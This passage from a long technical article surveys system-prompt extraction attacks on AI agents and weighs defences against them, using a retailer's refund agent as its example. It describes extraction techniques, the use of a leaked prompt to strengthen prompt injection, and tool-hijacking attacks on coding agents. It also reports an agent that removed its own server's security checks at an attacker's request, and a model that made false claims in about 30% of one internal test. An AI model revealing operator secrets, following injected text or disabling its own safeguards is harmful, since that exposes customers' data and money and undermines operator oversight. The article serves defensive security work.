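The source code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI contains their prompts, so the researchers could check those two results directly. They do not identify the reference text for the three closed products, which makes those scores harder to interpret. But the recovered prompts included details such as rules against jailbreaks and the scope of content filters, which could help someone plan a later attack.

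### The result of 41 models out of 41

*Just Ask* reports that its agent extracted the system prompt from all 41 commercial models it tried. For most of these models, the researchers had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if the model's answers agreed with each other. They measured how similar the answers were when they repeated a strategy and when they changed it, and required an average similarity of at least 0.7. Only 19 of the 41 models would have met a threshold of 0.85.

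Agreement shows that a model describes itself consistently. It could do this without reading a prompt, because training has already taught it that it is a helpful assistant that declines dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues classify only one of the 41 recoveries (2%) as verbatim, 12 as containing detailed rules, and 28 (68%) as weak paraphrases with a basic identity and generic principles.

It is also unclear whether most of these models had a hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. The caller normally supplies the system prompt on such an API, as Serpa and colleagues did when they used OpenRouter. If the caller supplies none, the model has no operator's instructions to reveal, although the provider may add its own text.

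Some of the answers suggest there was no prompt. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, which would be strange if they had a prompt from their actual developer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave general principles but said it had no document it could quote.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Grok 4.1 Fast. It returned policy text, including formatting marks, with a similarity of 0.89 to a prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. The text may have come from Grok's system prompt, or Grok may have learned the published version in training. The researchers also found a strong correlation (0.94) between agreement and accuracy, but they measured it in conversations where they knew the prompt. Running the same questions with an empty system prompt would have shown how much agreement occurs when there is nothing to leak.

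The result therefore shows that 41 models gave fairly consistent accounts of their own behaviour, which is weak evidence that a model will recite an operator's instructions.

### Known secrets and live applications

Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem by planting the secret themselves. They gave each of 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code, and only an exact match counted as a success. Seventeen models could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. The agent got the code from 296 of the remaining 346, or 86%.

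The attack took little skill. The first technique, a request to translate the instructions into French, obtained the code from 116 models. The agent later worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 more.

The remaining 50 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did not reveal the code. In roughly 2,700 further conversations, mostly with the resistant models, the researchers obtained it only once more. This suggests that the newest models protect a planted secret much better than older ones. It doesn't prove they are secure, because another technique might work and the exact-match test ignores partial or encoded leaks. The test also used a short prompt and no tools, so it doesn't show how the same models would behave as the retailer's agent.

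Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 live applications on six commercial platforms, where developers had written real system prompts. They judged that 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. Some developers confirmed the leak. In other cases, the researchers required consistent content in at least seven of ten repetitions, and two people then reviewed the results. Repetition is weaker evidence than a match with a known original, but these applications did have prompts to reveal.

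Every leaked prompt contained working instructions. About 5% also revealed workflow details such as tool parameters, and 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as keys and private addresses. One popular travel planner had the key for a mapping service in its system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

### Instructions not to disclose the prompt

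About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure. This shows that the instruction often fails, though not how many leaks it prevents.

Zheng and colleagues wrote their own prompts and used them to compare instructions in a controlled test on four models. A lower similarity means the agent recovered less.

| Model | No instruction | Plain "do not reveal" instruction | Description of the attacks |
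|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average by 6%, though Claude's score rose slightly. The longer instruction, which described the attacker's strategies and told the model how to respond, reduced the average by 18%.

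The reductions are more informative than the scores. The test prompts were built from what the same models had revealed about themselves earlier, so a model could have produced similar text from training alone. A remaining similarity of 0.587 therefore doesn't show how much of the prompt still leaked.

The team had first put keys in the test prompts but found them impractical to extract. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the models that later revealed the code in Serpa and colleagues' prompt. Models may be less likely to reveal a string when the prompt calls it a key, and that prompt didn't call the code a key. The two teams also used different techniques, which may also explain the difference, so an operator can't rely on calling a secret a key to protect it.

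*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found protective instructions effective. Its tests used hand-written attacks that tried to extract the exact text. An instruction can work well against such attacks and still fail against an attacking agent that varies its approach or accepts a paraphrase.

A protective instruction adds little enough text to be worth including anyway. The longer version in *Just Ask* has about 2,500 characters, and the retailer's harness would send it five times in the conversation about the broken mugs. *PSM* (2025) describes a program that writes and improves such an instruction automatically, without access to the model's internals.

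### Filters on questions and answers

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any answer that shares a run of words with the system prompt. Zhuang and colleagues tested one that looked for five matching tokens in a row, and it protected 113 of 264 combinations of model and prompt (43%). An attacker can avoid a match by asking the model to translate or encode the prompt.

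*PromptKeeper* uses a statistical test to judge whether an answer depends too closely on the system prompt. If it seems to, the model writes a replacement from a dummy prompt, because a visible refusal would itself give the attacker information. When Yang and colleagues tested this on one small model, Llama 2, the leak score was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.4 to 6.1 for defences that only added text to the prompt. But the filter often mistook harmless answers for leaks, so the usefulness of ordinary answers fell to 4.0 out of 10, compared with at least 7.1 for the added text.

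*Proxy Barrier* filters input by giving each user message to a second model whose only task is to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the message has probably overridden its instructions, so the system blocks it. The reported effectiveness is up to 98.8%, but each message requires an extra model call.

General prompt-injection detectors may be worse at catching extraction requests, because a request to summarise or translate may not contain an obvious attempt to take control. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a leading detector, caught only 38% of their extraction requests.

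### Replacing or encoding the prompt

Some defences remove the readable prompt from the model's context. A model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. ProxyPrompt, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, replaces the embeddings of the system prompt with new ones that need not correspond to any words. A training program adjusts them to minimise the sum of two errors:

total error = difference from the original agent's answers + difference from a decoy text when someone asks for the prompt

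The first term keeps the agent useful, and the second makes the model answer requests for its instructions with an unrelated sentence the operator has chosen. The program uses 100 typical user questions for each prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

The researchers collected 193 extraction requests from earlier work and tried them on three open models. ProxyPrompt protected 250 of the 264 combinations (95%). The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a way to feed it embeddings directly. A company that rents a model through an ordinary text API has neither, although Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer ProxyPrompt's training as a service.

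Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, encode the prompt as system vectors, numbers that steer the model's internal processing without putting the instructions in the context as text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, system vectors lowered the leak score to between 1.1 and 2.0 out of 10, but answers scored only 4.0 to 4.4 for usefulness, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for added instructions. The training examples cover only some of the situations a prompt describes, so the vectors can lose rules that the examples don't cover. The tests used small models, and a larger one might lose less.

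Encoding the system prompt can offer some protection against attackers with code access. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a related method and found that attackers who could inspect the encoded prompt could not recover meaningful text in realistic scenarios. Encoding helps only if the sandbox contains no readable copy of the prompt. Even then, someone who steals the encoded prompt and has the same open model may be able to run a copy of the agent without reading its instructions.

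| Defence | Requires | Main cost | Protection against code access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to disclose | Nothing beyond the prompt | A longer prompt in every request | None; a program can open a file without asking the model |
| Output filter | A copy of the prompt outside the sandbox | Blocked or worse answers | Very little; a program can encode its output or send it another way |
| Input filter | A detector or second model | Delay, and a price for each check | Very little; the program may look harmless or arrive in a software package |
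| Encoded prompt | Model weights and training for each prompt | Possible loss of rules and quality | Some, if no readable copy is in the sandbox |

The retailer rents its model through a text API, so it can use only the first three. Even with an encoded system prompt, the customer's record and order would still be exposed, because they enter the context as text during the chat.

### What may enter the model's context

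OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of AI security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The same reasoning applies to everything else in the model's context. Operators can limit the context to items that the model needs for the current task and that everyone who might obtain its output is allowed to read word for word.

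That group can include people outside the chat. The marketplace seller who plants text in an order note can't see the customer's conversation but might receive data from it if one of the agent's tools can send messages. So the operator has to consider both who can influence the agent and where its output can go.

Keys don't meet the first condition, because the server code can use them without the model. In the retailer's chat, a customer's own order meets both conditions, but a staff note that the customer may be committing fraud does not, so the server should remove the note before returning the rest of the record.

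The model needs the tool definitions, so engineers should write them as if customers will read them. Once the harness supplies the customer number, engineers can delete its format from the definitions.

The $50 limit is harder to classify, because the model uses it to decide when to involve staff. The retailer can accept that customers will learn the limit, or move the decision into the server code. Moving the decision keeps the rule out of the prompt, but a customer who receives $49 immediately and has to wait for approval of $51 can still infer the limit.

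## Judging how serious each loss is

A customer gains very little by learning that refunds above $50 go to a member of staff, but with the database key they can copy every order. Most items in the retailer's inventory fall between these two in seriousness. Security specialists disagree about how serious it is to leak a system prompt or tool list, and the answer affects how much work engineers should put into hiding this text.

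### OWASP's position and its 2026 revision

In its 2025 list of risks, OWASP argues that the real danger comes from what the operator stored in the system prompt or relied on it to enforce, not from the disclosure itself. The operator's mistake might be putting a database password where the model can read it, or letting the model decide which users may see which records. OWASP adds that attackers can work out most of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds, so hiding the exact wording achieves little.

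One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. Knowing the limit isn't enough, though, because a $6,000 transfer goes through only if nothing else in the bank's systems checks the amount. If nothing does, the transfer could also go through for someone who had never seen the prompt. The retailer's $50 refund limit has the same weakness as long as it exists only in the prompt.

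Leaks can still help attackers, according to the same OWASP entry. A prompt that names the type of database could help an attacker choose an attack that works on it. In another scenario, an attacker reads the prompt's list of prohibitions, then uses prompt injection to get past them and run code.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August, which renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" and widened it to include developer instructions, tool definitions and policy text. The central advice is the same. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, developers should assume outsiders can discover all of this material, keep keys out of it, and never use it as the only control on permissions. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, summarises the goal as a design in which disclosure has little security impact.

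The wider entry brings OWASP closer to its critics. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from SecureFlag, another training company, rates a leak under this entry as informational if the text contains no secrets and no rules that matter for security. It rates a leak as critical if the text contains keys, or if the application depends on the secrecy of its rules to control access. SecureFlag also describes a case in between, where an attacker obtains only the tool definitions, which contain no key but show which tools and parameters to target. It therefore recommends giving the model only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and leaving hints about roles and authorization out of the descriptions.

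The entry fell from seventh to eighth place in the new edition. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third. According to HackerDNA, a community vote made up 75% of the ranking and incident records made up 25%, with 6,639 incidents detailed enough to classify. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that expert judgment and the incident records agree most clearly on excessive agency.

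Incident records probably undercount prompt leaks, though. A company may never notice that someone has copied its prompt, and a report on a later break-in may not mention how the attacker learned which tool to use.

### Casco's three cases

Brandel (2025), in *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, calls indifference to leaked prompts a dangerous misconception. Brandel wrote the article for Casco, which sells security services, and it ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. In April 2025, Brandel tested the 16 publicly accessible AI agents from the latest group of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and compromised seven. Each vulnerability took less than 30 minutes to exploit. The article does not name the companies, which have since fixed the flaws.

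In one case, Brandel got an agent to reveal its system prompt and then its tool definitions. One tool retrieved a user's messages and accepted any user number as a parameter. The product displayed user numbers in its web addresses, and one was visible in the company's demonstration video. With that number, Brandel could retrieve that user's name, email address, documents and messages, because the server did not check whether the person asking was entitled to the data.

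Another company's prompt listed things the agent must not do. The list showed that the agent had a tool for running code and suggested which limits to test. Brandel found that the agent could write to the file that started its own server, and that this file also contained the security checks. At Brandel's request, the agent rewrote the file without the checks, which let Brandel run any code with administrator rights.

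A third company's agent had a tool that created databases from a template. The tool took the template's address as a parameter, so an attacker could supply the address of their own template. The prompt also mentioned a file name that revealed the type of database. Brandel explains that a malicious template could have copied each new user's data to a table that only the attacker could see. The article doesn't report that Brandel collected any data this way.

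Brandel found targets in the prompts and tool definitions, but each attack also needed a flaw in the software. A permission check on the server would have limited the leaked message tool to the user's own messages. If the server file had been read-only, the agent could not have removed the security checks. A fixed list of approved templates would have stopped the third attack. Brandel likewise calls it a major red flag when a tool's authorization depends on the model following its prompt.

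The article doesn't show how much time the leaks saved. An attacker could probably have discovered the code tool by asking the agent to calculate something, and the database tool by asking for a database. Finding the exact name of a parameter might have taken longer. To measure the time saved, Casco would have needed a second group of testers who attacked the same agents without seeing their prompts.

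### Where the two positions differ

Meiri (2026), who manages security research at Akamai, supports Casco's view in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, citing Akamai's research on more than 170 AI assistants. Meiri describes attackers who begin with harmless-looking questions about an assistant's tools, roles and refusals. Together, the answers can let them tailor a generic attack to that application. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and plans to add a detector for such questions, so it also has a commercial interest in this argument. Meiri writes that hidden context exposure has become more prominent in OWASP's list. The entry has broadened in scope, but it has not risen in rank.

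OWASP, Casco and Akamai all want important checks to run outside the model, but they differ over how serious a leak is while some of those checks are missing. OWASP advises finding and fixing the weaknesses, after which the text can be public. Casco and Akamai are more concerned with the period before that, when the operator doesn't know about every weakness and a leaked tool list helps attackers find them first.

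Both positions are reasonable, and an operator can act on both. The retailer should assume that customers can read the tool definitions, and fix any weaknesses that would expose. It should also remove unnecessary details from the definitions in case its engineers missed any weaknesses. But it can't justify leaving out a permission check by saying that outsiders don't know about the tool.

Leaked tool definitions and server code also let an attacker prepare out of the retailer's sight. Someone who explores the tools through the chat window sends many unusual messages, which the retailer can log and limit. Someone who has copied the definitions and code from a sandbox can instead study them offline for weeks and return with a single request. This makes the leak more serious than the information alone would suggest, at least for an operator that watches its logs.

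### How ExtraHerO recovers prompts

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much a stolen prompt helps in a later attack. Their extraction method, ExtraHerO, starts with an outline of a typical agent's prompt, covering role, workflow, output format, tools and restrictions. One model sends the target questions to fill in the outline, and a second compares the answers with the outline to identify what is still missing. The method then extracts the prompt part by part, using the text already recovered to make the questions more specific.

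A target may invent instructions when someone keeps asking for more, so the method also monitors its own progress. After each round it calculates:

gain = number of new distinct tokens / number of distinct tokens in the previous version

If the previous version had 200 distinct tokens and the new one adds 20, the gain is 0.10. The method stops when the gain has stayed below a threshold for several rounds and the description of what is missing has stopped changing. A threshold of 0.15 worked best in the researchers' tests. If the text keeps growing but the description of what is missing stays the same, the new text is probably made up, and the method starts again with a different approach.

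The researchers tested ExtraHerO on a chatbot with 150 system prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. They also tested six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers. These agents don't normally show users the model's full answers, so the researchers put their questions on a malicious web page. The agent read the questions on the screen and typed its answers into a text field on the page. An agent can therefore leak its prompt through the actions it takes, even if it has no chat window.

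The researchers scored each method by counting how many key terms it recovered from the original prompt, such as tool names, parameters and restrictions. ExtraHerO recovered an average of 31% of these terms from the chatbot's prompts, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. Its results on the agents ranged from 77% for MobileAgent to 4% for SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very long. The earlier methods recovered no key terms in most of the agent tests.

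One of the chatbot's prompts was for a warehouse assistant. ExtraHerO recovered the names of all three tools and the rule to check predicted demand when stock falls below 10 units. It also added duties that the original didn't contain, such as regulatory compliance and quality control. An attacker can't tell the real rules from the added ones without testing them.

### The effect of an instruction against disclosure

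Li and colleagues also added an instruction to the chatbot's prompts to ignore requests for its instructions or configuration. The share of key terms that ExtraHerO recovered then fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, a 71% reduction. The overall similarity between the recovered and original prompts fell by only 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6 out of 100.

The difference between these two reductions matters when an operator judges a leak, because the attacker still learned roughly what the assistant did but missed most of the tool names and specific rules, which are the parts most likely to help in an attack. Zheng and colleagues measured only similarity when they tested similar instructions, so they may have understated this benefit. However, none of the methods Li and colleagues tried had been designed to get around a defence, and an attacker who expected the instruction might recover more.

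### Testing the rise from 13% to 77%

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues used the recovered prompts in a prompt injection attack on the chatbot. The attack succeeded in 13.33% of cases without a recovered prompt and in 76.67% with one from ExtraHerO. If each of the 150 prompts was tested once, the attack succeeded 20 and 115 times, respectively.

Much of this increase may have come from a change in the attack's wording. Without a recovered prompt, the attack openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a familiar request that developers train models to resist. With a recovered prompt, the attack asked for the same output but presented it as a simple acknowledgement of the text that followed. The second wording would probably have worked better even if that text had been useless.

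The results for the other extraction methods make it possible to check this, because their recovered prompts went into the same new wording:

| Source of the recovered prompt | Key terms recovered | Later attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the original wording | None | 13.33% |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% |
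| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

Output2prompt is a method for guessing a prompt from the model's ordinary answers. It recovered almost none of the key terms, yet the attack success rate rose by 27 percentage points, 43% of the total increase of 63 points. Some of those 27 points may come from the general description of the chatbot that output2prompt produced, but very little can have come from knowledge of specific tools or rules.

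The other 36 points, the difference between output2prompt and ExtraHerO, are better evidence that the contents helped, because the wording was the same in both. But the text T-GPS recovered led to many more successful attacks than the text from direct requests, even though it contained fewer key terms. The length and style of the recovered text may therefore have mattered as well as its accuracy. The researchers could have separated these effects by testing the new wording with an unrelated prompt of the same length, and then with the real one.

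The attack also only had to make the chatbot print a harmless phrase chosen by the researchers, which required no tool, permission or private data. To get an improper refund from the retailer, an attacker would need the model to call the refund tool and the server to accept the call. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, so the percentages are not a good guide to how current models behave.

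The researchers ran a more realistic version on the six agents, in which the attacker owned a website and wanted to stop visitors' agents from completing their tasks. Without the recovered prompt, the page told the agent to finish immediately. When the attacker had the prompt, another model searched it for the name of the action that ends a task, and the page told the agent to use that action. ExtraHerO improved the success rate by an average of 30.5% over earlier extraction methods. It did less well on one agent, BrowserUse, but the researchers found another action in the leaked tool descriptions that could send the agent to a different page.

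Exact action names had a clear purpose in this attack, so the result supports Casco's argument better than the chatbot test does. But it doesn't show how often an attacker would have succeeded by guessing the names. Many agents have an action called something like "stop" or "finish", and an attacker could list several possible names on a page.

### Tool instructions in coding agents

A related study, *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025), examined the parts of the prompt that concern tools, including the tool definitions, the required format for calls, the related safety rules and the results tools return. The researchers tested six coding agents, including Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code, and one chat application. The coding agents can do considerable damage because they run commands on programmers' computers.

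The attacker in this study supplies a malicious tool that the user connects to the agent. The researchers first used it to extract the agent's prompt, then looked for weaknesses in how the agent handled tools, and then wrote misleading text for the tool's description or results. All seven products were vulnerable to at least one form of the attack. In six, the misleading text could stop the agent from working properly. The attacker could also make the six coding agents run a command, although Claude Code did so only when the tool's results contained misleading text as well.

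With GPT-5, the version of the attack that used both the description and the results succeeded in nine of ten attempts on Cursor and none of ten on Cline. The model was the same in both products, so the harness and its instructions made a large difference, which is one reason an attacker might want to read them.

A leaked definition can expose a weak check, as with Cline's tool for running commands. The model sets a parameter indicating whether each command needs the user's approval. If the user has switched on automatic approval, an attacker only has to get the model to mark a dangerous command as safe. Anyone who reads the definition can see this immediately. The weakness comes from letting the model decide whether approval is needed, and a fixed rule in the harness would remove it even if the definition were public.

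Xie and colleagues say their attacks require stealing the system prompt first, but they didn't try the attacks without it, so we can't tell from their study whether the prompt was necessary or only convenient. An attacker could have obtained Claude Code's prompts from the installed software anyway. The retailer is also less exposed to this kind of attack than a programmer, because its customers can't connect new tools to the support agent. The closest equivalent would be a compromised MCP server or misleading text in a tool's results, such as the marketplace seller's note on an order.

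### The Claude Code source leak

Prompts and tool definitions describe what an agent can do, while source code also shows how the program does it. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code's command-line program. Companies usually compress such code before release, which makes it hard to read. But the package that users download for version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the original so that the company's own engineers can trace errors.

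*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the source map and published the decoded code. It ran to more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Anthropic removed the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub. The company blamed human error in packaging the release, denied that there had been a security breach, and said the leak had exposed no user or customer data.

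Anthropic then sent GitHub copyright notices. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 1 that GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories in response. This went too far, and Anthropic later reduced its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reposts a PCMag report. Removing the public copies could not retrieve the code from people who had already downloaded it. Copyright also protects a program's text but not the ideas behind it, so a competitor could study the design and write its own version.

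The leak exposed a lot of commercially valuable information that competitors could use without attacking anyone. Readers could see how Claude Code separates more than 40 tools from the model, divides work among subagents and shortens long conversations. They also found features that Anthropic had not announced, including an agent called Kairos that would run continuously in the background. The files also referred to an internal test result in which a new version of a model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version.

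The code could also make security flaws easier to find. Claude Code uses permission gates, which are checks that limit what each tool may do. An attacker with the source code can read these checks and look for a case the programmers overlooked. The compressed program already ran on users' computers, so a determined attacker could have studied it before the leak, but the original code made this much faster. It also helped well-meaning researchers find flaws, which they could then report.

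*Inside Claude Code* documents a commercial loss, the exposure of the design, product plans and test results. It doesn't describe an attack that used the code, but it covers only the immediate aftermath, and a flaw found by reading source code may not become known for months. An operator in Anthropic's position should review the exposed checks without waiting for evidence of harm.

Such a leak would do little commercial harm to the retailer, which sells mugs and lamps. A competitor would gain little from the refund code. The security harm could be worse than it was for Anthropic, because the code would show how the server handles real money, and the retailer's small team may have reviewed it less thoroughly.

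### Ranking the retailer's losses

The retailer's engineers now rank the items they found in the sandbox. They have already removed most of them, but the ranking tells them which ones to check for most carefully in every new version. They judge each item by four criteria:

- **Direct use:** what someone could do with the item immediately, without finding another flaw.
- **Help to a later attack:** how much time or guesswork it would save an attacker.
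- **Commercial value:** what a competitor or a buyer of stolen data would gain.
- **Ease of replacement:** whether the retailer could make the stolen copy useless.

Direct use counts most because the other kinds of harm require further steps. The ranking assumes the attacker obtains a complete and accurate copy, which is realistic for someone with code access.

| Rank | Item | Direct use | Help to a later attack | Commercial value | Ease of replacement |
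|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key to the order database | Reads every order | High | High, through the data | Easy, but copied data stays copied |
| 2 | Last month's orders; results from earlier chats | Fraud against customers | Medium; contains real order numbers | High | Impossible |
| 3 | Session token | May allow someone to pose as the sandbox | Medium | None | Easy; it expires with the chat |
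| 4 | Server code for refunds | None | High; shows which checks are missing | Low | Slow, but the retailer can repair flaws |
| 5 | Database layout and internal addresses | None | Medium; high with a key | Low | Slow |
| 6 | Tool definitions | None | Medium; high if the server lacks checks | Low | Easy to change, but the model must read them |
| 7 | System prompt | None | Low; medium if it is the only control | Low | Easy to change, but the new text can also leak |
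| 8 | Current calculation and three prices | None | None | None | Unnecessary; the customer knows the prices |

The key ranks as the most serious loss even though the retailer can replace it in minutes. Suppose the database holds 600,000 orders and the key allows a program to read 1,000 a second. The program could copy them all in ten minutes, probably before anyone noticed. Replacing the key would prevent further access, but whoever ran the program would still have the copied data.

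The file of last month's orders exposes fewer customers than the key does, but the retailer can't replace it. A criminal could write to a customer, quote the number of a real order and ask for payment. Old chat results belong in the same row because they may contain similar details about other customers.

Engineers should rank each key by what it opens and whether it can change anything. Losing a key that opens only an empty test database is much less serious than losing a file of customer orders. The key to the payment service, which should exist only on the MCP server, would rank above the order key because it can move money. Engineers should also rank the cloud metadata service with the keys.

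A less serious item can contain a more serious one. The refund code ranks fourth, but until the engineers have searched the project's version history and replaced any keys in it, they should treat losing the project folder as seriously as losing a key. The same applies to the package installer's settings, which may hold a password.

The ranking of the tool definitions and system prompt depends on whether missing server checks have been added. The refund tool takes a customer number, much like the message tool in Casco's first case, so a leaked definition shows an attacker what to change if the server doesn't check that number. The prompt reveals the $50 limit, and an attacker could find out in a few attempts whether anything enforces it. Once the server checks both the customer number and the limit, neither text helps an attacker much.

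Losing the system prompt might be much more serious for a different business. A competitor could write the retailer's seven lines of instructions in a few minutes, but a company that sells a specialised writing assistant may have spent months on its prompt, and a competitor could copy most of the product by copying the text. Li and colleagues treat system prompts as important intellectual property for this reason.

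The ranking lists the items separately, but an attacker in the original sandbox could have taken them all at once. The internal addresses give no access by themselves, but they show where to use the database key, and the database layout shows which tables contain people's names and addresses. As long as one sandbox holds all three, the engineers should rank the internal addresses and the layout as high as the key.

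## Deciding what runs inside the sandbox and what runs outside

The database key, internal addresses and database layout got into the retailer's sandbox by accident, so the engineers could remove them. In some designs, though, the agent needs such items in its environment because the harness or the MCP server runs there too. An attacker with code access can then read them even if nobody has made a mistake.

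Operators mostly choose between three arrangements. In a shared environment, one container holds the harness, system prompt, MCP servers and generated code. With a code-only sandbox, the harness and MCP servers run elsewhere, and the sandbox only runs generated programs and returns their output. A connected sandbox also lets those programs call some of the business tools through a narrow interface, while the server code stays outside.

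### One refund in each arrangement

Suppose the retailer had put everything in one container. When the customer reports the broken mugs, the harness reads the system prompt from a file there and gets the tool definitions from an MCP server running in the same container. The server connects to the order database and the payment service with keys stored in its settings. The model's few lines of Python then run in that container too. If a customer pastes in a program and gets it to run there, the customer can use it to read the prompt, tool definitions, server code and keys. The program can also use the payment key to move money, bypassing the refund tool's checks.

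Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, warns that this arrangement makes an agent's code and prompts much easier to steal. Chase also quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who points out that nothing in a shared environment can have more privileges than the agent's command line. If the refund tool can reach the payment service, so can any program the model writes. Separate user accounts inside the container can restrict this access by creating a boundary between the harness and the generated code, but a separate sandbox provides a stronger boundary.

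With a code-only sandbox, the model looks up the order and the customer's record through the harness, as in the original example. It then sends the sandbox a program containing three prices, and the sandbox returns $32. A customer who controlled that program would find Python, the prices and the few other items on the engineers' shortened list. The customer would still have to go through the model to open a record or issue a refund.

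In a connected sandbox, the model can write one longer program that finds the order, reads the customer's record, counts earlier refunds and calculates the amount. The program prints "$32, no earlier refunds", and the model then calls the refund tool directly. The model runs three times instead of five. Google's Gemini sandbox, which could call Google Flights through a local channel, is an example of a connected sandbox.

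| What a customer's program can get | Shared environment | Code-only sandbox | Connected sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Tool definitions | All four | No | Those of the tools that code may call |
| Server code | Yes | No | No |
| Database and payment keys | Yes | No | No |
| Orders and customer records | Everything the keys open | Only what the model copies into a program | Whatever the permitted calls return |
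| Ability to issue a refund | Yes, without the server's checks | No | Only if code may call the refund tool, and within the server's checks |

A program in a connected sandbox calls each tool through a stub, a small local function that forwards the call without passing it through the model. The server's permission checks must therefore be complete before an operator connects the sandbox.

### Calling business tools from generated code

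Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs on its worldwide network, introduced this method as Code Mode in September 2025, and Anthropic described the same idea two months later. By March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) had turned it on by default in its MCP portals, which give agents access to several MCP servers through one address.

Varda and Pai argue in *Code Mode* that models write code better than they call tools, because they have learned from millions of real software projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. Code can also pass data from one tool to another without sending it through the model. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales system. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

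A stub for the retailer's order tool might look like this:

```python
def find_order(order_number: str) -> dict:
    """Find one of the signed-in customer's orders.
    order_number: eight digits"""
    return forward("find_order", {"order_number": order_number})
```

The first line gives the tool's name, its one parameter and the type of result. The text in quotation marks comes from the tool definition. The last line passes the tool's name and the order number to the harness and waits for an answer. Anyone who can read the stub learns what the tool does and how to call it, which is about as much as the tool definition reveals. They don't learn the database query, the key, the server's address or the permission check. The harness adds the customer number from the sign-in after the call has left the sandbox, so the program can't change it.

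The results can disclose more than the stub does. The server should leave out fields such as the supplier's price, as well as the staff's fraud notes, because a program can print everything it receives.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes a Python program that calls tools as functions and runs in Anthropic's container. The program pauses at each tool call, and Anthropic's service sends the tool's name and arguments to the operator's harness. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the program continues. Claude sees only the program's final output.

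Cloudflare's version runs the code in an isolate, a lightweight compartment of a JavaScript engine that starts in a few milliseconds. Inside the isolate, the usual functions for opening a network connection produce an error. The code receives objects that can each call one MCP server. Every call goes first to the agent's supervising program outside the isolate, which adds the access token and forwards the request. The code therefore has no access token to steal and no general route to the internet.

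### How the model finds the right stub

Cloudflare's first version converts the tool definitions into a commented, typed programming interface and puts it in the model's context. Anthropic instead suggests storing each stub as a file in the sandbox, so that the model can browse the folders and read only the files it needs. This saves tokens, but a customer's program can then read the descriptions of every tool, including those unrelated to the customer's request.

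Cloudflare later moved the search into code as well. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a server that covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools, one for searching the interface description and one for running code against the interface. The full description never enters the model's context, but the search program can read all of it. This does Cloudflare little harm, because it publishes its interface for customers. A company that copied the design for its internal systems would give every search program a complete catalogue of them. To avoid this, the company could filter the description before passing it to the sandbox, leaving only the operations the user has permission to call.

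### Restricting what the code can call

The retailer could let generated code look up orders but require the model to call the refund tool directly. In Anthropic's service, an operator must list code execution as a permitted caller before code can use a tool, and each call carries a label showing whether it came from the model or from code. Anthropic describes the setting as guidance for Claude, so the retailer's harness should also check the label and refuse any refund call that came from code. An attacker could still try to get the model to call the refund tool directly, but generated code could no longer request hundreds of refunds in a loop.

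Refunds above $50 would need a direct call in any case. A program in Anthropic's container stops waiting for a tool's result after about four minutes, and staff may take longer than that to approve a refund. Anthropic also limits each block of Python to 90 seconds when the code calls tools.

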